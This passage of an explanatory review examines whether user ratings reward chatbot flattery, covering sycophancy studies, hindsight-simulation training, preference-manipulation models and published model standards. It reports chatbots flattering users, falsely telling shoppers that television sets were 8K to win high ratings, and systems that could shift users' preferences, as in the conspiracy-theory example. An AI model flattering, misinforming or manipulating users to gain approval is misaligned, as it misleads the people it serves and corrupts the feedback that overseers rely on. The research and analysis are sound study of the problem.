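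The study didn't measure flattery. The closest it came was one participant's remark that the repeated questions had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, and that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". That is the kind of second thought that would lead someone to withdraw a rating, but she was only one person and was talking about chatbots in general.

### How the evidence divides

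The GPT-4o update isn't clear evidence that many people changed their minds, because OpenAI doesn't say that the users who liked it in the trial later turned against it. The release reached far more people than the trial did, and those who disliked the update may have disliked it from the start.

| Source | Do ratings reward flattery? | Does flattery harm people? | Would people withdraw the rating? |
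|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, in three experiments | Probably, judging by what people intended straight afterwards | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Consistent with it, but no experiment on users | Some serious cases, at low rates | Low ratings where users showed regret, but no second rating |
| OpenAI | Its own diagnosis, with several causes mixed together | A concern, but no measurements | No evidence from the same users |
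| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Lower trust among eight people, without measuring flattery |

Indirect evidence suggests that some people would withdraw a rating. Participants in the experiments often praised the flattering chatbot for being objective. If they had learned that it would have taken anyone's side, they would have lost one reason to rate it highly. The man who skipped the wedding would have lost one too, if he clicked thumbs-up because he thought the verdict was impartial.

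Researchers have begun to test what happens when people get this kind of information. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. As the title indicates, the labels changed how people saw the system but didn't stop it from influencing them. So a person might come to think less of a flattering answer and still not ring his brother. A label is also much less likely to make him reflect than a year without hearing from his brother.

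### People who want to be told what to do

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings in their data may be high because people have a lasting wish to defer. A widower who hates writing letters might ask a chatbot to answer forty condolence cards and be as glad of it a year later as he was that evening. His thumbs-up would then be a good guide to his considered preference, even if a researcher worried that he had handed over something personal.

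The researchers don't treat deference as a problem in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and in their view this harms a patient only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that go against the patient's values. But a transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers could usually measure only the potential for harm. The widower's conversation might look to them much like that of a man who can't bring himself to write to his children without asking a chatbot what he feels.

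Waiting to see who complains doesn't fully distinguish these two men, because regret also depends on luck. A woman who sends her ex-boyfriend a message Claude wrote, then finds he has blocked her, may say the words weren't hers. If he had replied warmly, she might have been delighted with the same message, even though Claude would still have written it.

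## Can feedback be collected so that it tracks what users endorse?

The simplest way to find out whether the man who skipped his brother's wedding still stands by his thumbs-up is to ask him again a year later. By then he will know how the quarrel turned out, but his new rating, like regret, will depend partly on luck. The developer will probably have replaced the chatbot, and the man may have forgotten the conversation or may ignore the request. Even the browser extension in the eight-person study collected second ratings for fewer than half of the conversations.

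### Simulating the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show raters a language model's prediction of what will happen after the conversation, instead of waiting for the real outcome. They reason that someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the guess. A chatbot trained on such ratings can then score higher by making people too hopeful.

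Their main test is an online shop, where the method (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) has five steps:

1. A shopper who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot about three sets. The chatbot can look up each set's features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper decides which set to buy, if any.
3. A language model serving as a "world model" predicts what happens next, for example that the set arrives and turns out not to be 8K.
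4. The shopper learns the outcome, compares the whole experience with another one and picks the better of the two.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

With ordinary feedback, the shopper compares the conversations before learning any outcome. The developer can also keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by claiming a TV is 8K.

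Liang and colleagues scored each shopper's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. A purchase that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who needed an 8K TV and paid $1,600 when the cheapest one cost $1,000 would score 0.625.

They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, with a larger Llama model playing both the shopper and the world model. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot received an average rating of 0.97 from simulated shoppers on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' average score was −0.71. At least 71% of them must therefore have bought something that failed their requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two of the three TV sets were 8K when none was. After training with hindsight, the average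 rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average score was higher, at 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the small model made the predictions itself, though less accurately.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way, this time based on Llama-3-8B. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met their requirement.

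| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got similar ratings at first, although one served people much better. People who used the worse one lowered their ratings within minutes, once they knew what they had bought. But the researchers had told them what to shop for, and a single checkable fact changed their minds. They were reacting to false information, which is easier to recognise afterwards than flattery. A separate test measured how far a model's answers shift to suit the user's preferences. Training with hindsight lowered the original model's score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate feedback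 raised it to 0.700.

People who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could therefore avoid a lower rating. The same could happen with a chatbot that talked a user out of applying for a job she would have got. The researchers also tried giving simulated shoppers full information, which is hard to do outside an invented shop.

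Liang and colleagues prove that, as the simulated period gets longer, a rater's choices can get arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees every consequence. The length needed depends on the advice. A shopper learns most of what matters about a television in the first week, but the man who missed the wedding may not feel the main effects for years. If each week after a conversation matters 1% less than the week before, the first four weeks account for only about 4% of the total weight, and the first year for about 41%.

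For the wedding, the world model would also have to predict how his brother would react, with no product description to consult. If it predicted that families usually make up, training would favour advice to hold out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple prediction may not be enough for long chains of events. But simulation, unlike waiting, lets a developer generate many possible outcomes for the same answer and average the ratings, which reduces the effect of luck.

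### Asking people what they want

A developer can also ask people what they want before they see any answers, but general priorities are a weak guide to how they want a particular question answered. In the PRISM data, concrete requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how people rated length better than their general priorities did. A woman who says she values accuracy may want one line on whether she can drink wine with her antibiotics and two pages on a clause in her lease, so her stated priority doesn't determine how long an answer should be.

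She could instead tell the chatbot to keep its answers under 100 words. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, tone, depth and format are defaults that users can change. A model may also adjust its style from hints in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. A model may therefore give an excited user a livelier answer, but her excitement shouldn't change the facts in it.

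A 100-word limit would suit the question about antibiotics but would be too short for the one about the lease. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why preferences about length carry over badly from one task to another. Within a narrow task such as maths homework, people usually know how much extra length they would accept for a more reliable answer, but that trade-off is a poor guide elsewhere.

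Instructions can also conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Refusing would overrule what she wants now, but if the assistant always obeys the latest request, her first instruction was useless.

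Alice's two instructions conflict in the same way as the smoker's choices on Sunday and Wednesday, and a third instruction wouldn't show which of them deserves more weight. A practical compromise would be to let her cancel the rule from the next day, as participants in the phone experiment could change their limits, so that she could change her mind but not on impulse.

### Training towards a written standard

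Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their systems to behave, and use them in training. In one method, a system drafts an answer, criticises it against written principles and revises it. The developer then trains the system on the revised answers. The revision can remove a flattering remark that users would have rewarded.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's chatbot to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. The chatbot should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in her interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also covers standards that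 users might not mention even if asked, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in.

OpenAI says that its Model Spec commits it to optimising answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Avoiding sycophancy is one of the Spec's defaults. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was already supposed to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", as *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes it. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update about ten weeks later, which shows that a company can publish a sound standard and still reward something else in training.

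OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the document. Training may lag behind the latest version, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. OpenAI has published test scenarios based on the document to find such failures. A model that passes these tests does what OpenAI wrote down, which users may or may not endorse.

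The constitution mentions reflective endorsement directly, but a chatbot can only infer from a conversation what a particular person would endorse. The widower with the condolence cards may always be glad of the help, or he may later wish he had written to his wife's sister himself. To check how often a chatbot guesses right, Anthropic would need people's later judgments, which are hard to collect.

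### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should stop training AI systems to satisfy people's preferences and instead train them to meet norms suited to their role. For a general chatbot, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant.

They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. An annotator who compares two replies about a rash she doesn't have is judging how well each reply serves its purpose, not reporting what she wants. Her preference is evidence about a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

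The rest of their argument concerns users, whose preferences change as they learn, get used to their circumstances or take up a new way of life. A developer could aim at the preferences a user would have with better information, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution. But some changes don't come from learning. If a man gradually comes to care more about his garden than his career, neither his old preferences nor his new ones are better informed. An assistant can follow a norm here without settling which preferences are his real ones.

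Suppose a woman asks whether to give up her job to look after her mother. On their account, a good assistant wouldn't assume it knew how much her job and her mother's care each mattered to her. It would help her understand the options and leave the choice to her, since there may be no best answer. It would let her change her mind, avoid manipulating her, and consider other people, including her mother. It would still need to learn her preferences, but would use them as information about how to help.

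People disagree about what makes a good assistant, such as whether it should argue with them or do as it is told. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't settle this and that society will have to, through agreement among the people affected. They would sometimes give certain people more say. For instance, if most users wanted a chatbot to reproduce copyrighted stories, the stories' writers might get a veto.

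One defence they offer for the veto is that everyone would prefer it on reflection, once people understood its costs and benefits. This defence still relies on considered preferences, but about rules rather than individual answers. That doesn't defeat it, because people may find it easier to think carefully about one rule than about thousands of separate answers. But a developer would still need a way to find out which rules people would agree to.

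Asking people to apply a standard doesn't stop flattery from misleading them either. Participants in the flattery experiments who called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" were applying a standard, and they still misjudged it.

Norms change too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix the signal when developers collect the data, so a system in use keeps following that signal as its users and the world change. A written standard can also go out of date, though a developer can revise a document more easily than collect new ratings. Askell and colleagues expect to revise theirs and say that parts of it may later look deeply wrong.

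### When a system changes what people want

Hindsight feedback works in the online shop because the shopper wants an 8K television before and after the purchase. The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that her preferences stay fixed. A chatbot that talks to people every day for a year may change what they want, and therefore the standard they later use to judge it.

Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem. They use θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges a system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, and the same action can get a different score under each θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every θ the person could reach.

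In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each showing at −100. But the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

| Whose judgment counts | Total score for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
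| Bob as he is when the system acts | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system trained to please Bob at each moment would convert him if it could plan at least three steps ahead. A system trained on his final judgment would convert him even with only one step, because the converted Bob approves of the change. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that judging a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. They think standard training on ratings resembles this, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

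Asking later can still help with other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks but makes people trust the site less over time, so a company that looks only at immediate clicks will show too much of it. Measuring over a longer period corrects this because disappointed readers come to judge clickbait more harshly, whereas Bob comes to judge the conspiracy theories more kindly. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and were pleased with the conversations may be like Bob.

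Using Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same approach can trap other people. If a user already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer collected his ratings, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would then dislike, and would keep encouraging him to stay in it.

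A more cautious rule would let the system act only in ways that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. The rule could also stop an assistant from giving someone useful help, because one possible version of her would object. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

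Carroll and colleagues also point out that the scores can't show whether a change is welcome. A coach who gets a reluctant man to love running could produce the same scores as the system that converts Bob. Most people would approve of the coach because running is good for the man, or because the coach was open about what he was doing, but neither reason appears in the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that nobody has an obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people often help friends through such changes acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

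### Who decides what users would endorse?

A developer who discounts a thumbs-up because the user wouldn't endorse it on reflection makes a claim that nobody can check at the time. The claim may also serve the developer's interests. For example, a company could save on computing costs by deciding that its users would, on reflection, prefer shorter answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to serve the combined preferences of humanity. Their own proposal carries a milder form of that risk if a few companies decide what a good assistant is.

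Immediate ratings are useful because they come from the user, who knows why she asked, what she already knew and what she could do with the answer. The developer usually sees only the text. The user also rates the answer at the time she needs it. If a chatbot comforts her on the night her father dies, it isn't clear why her judgment a year later, when she no longer needs comforting, should count for more. A developer that dismisses low ratings as unreflective may also miss that its chatbot is preachy or wrong.

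In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the spec, the model should write the plan, and insisting on ethical justification would be a mistake. A user would be right to give such a reply a thumbs-down, even if OpenAI's staff disliked tobacco. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

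In the constitution, Askell and colleagues are more willing to have a chatbot consider a user's wellbeing, but they also warn it against moralising and assuming too much about what people "really" want. They worry that even a well-meant rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a system trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping them.

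Correcting a rating is easiest to justify when the rating rests on a factual mistake. The shopper who praised the chatbot wanted an 8K television and didn't get one, so a developer that discounts her praise is applying her own standard, whereas discounting the grieving woman's rating because the developer thinks she ought to want less comfort would impose the developer's standard on her. For the man who skipped the wedding, the justification depends on why he liked the answer. If he thought it was impartial, he was mistaken about a fact. If he knew that the chatbot would take his side and wanted that, a developer that trains it to disagree with him needs another reason, such as the harm to his brother.

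The developer can still tell the user what it has done and let him ask for something else. Publishing the standard helps, though most users will never read it and few can change it. Lawfare asks who outside Anthropic may get a role in shaping the constitution, and finds it unclear what the document means for the average user. OpenAI takes public comments on the Model Spec and says many of its changes came from them, but its own staff approve the final text.
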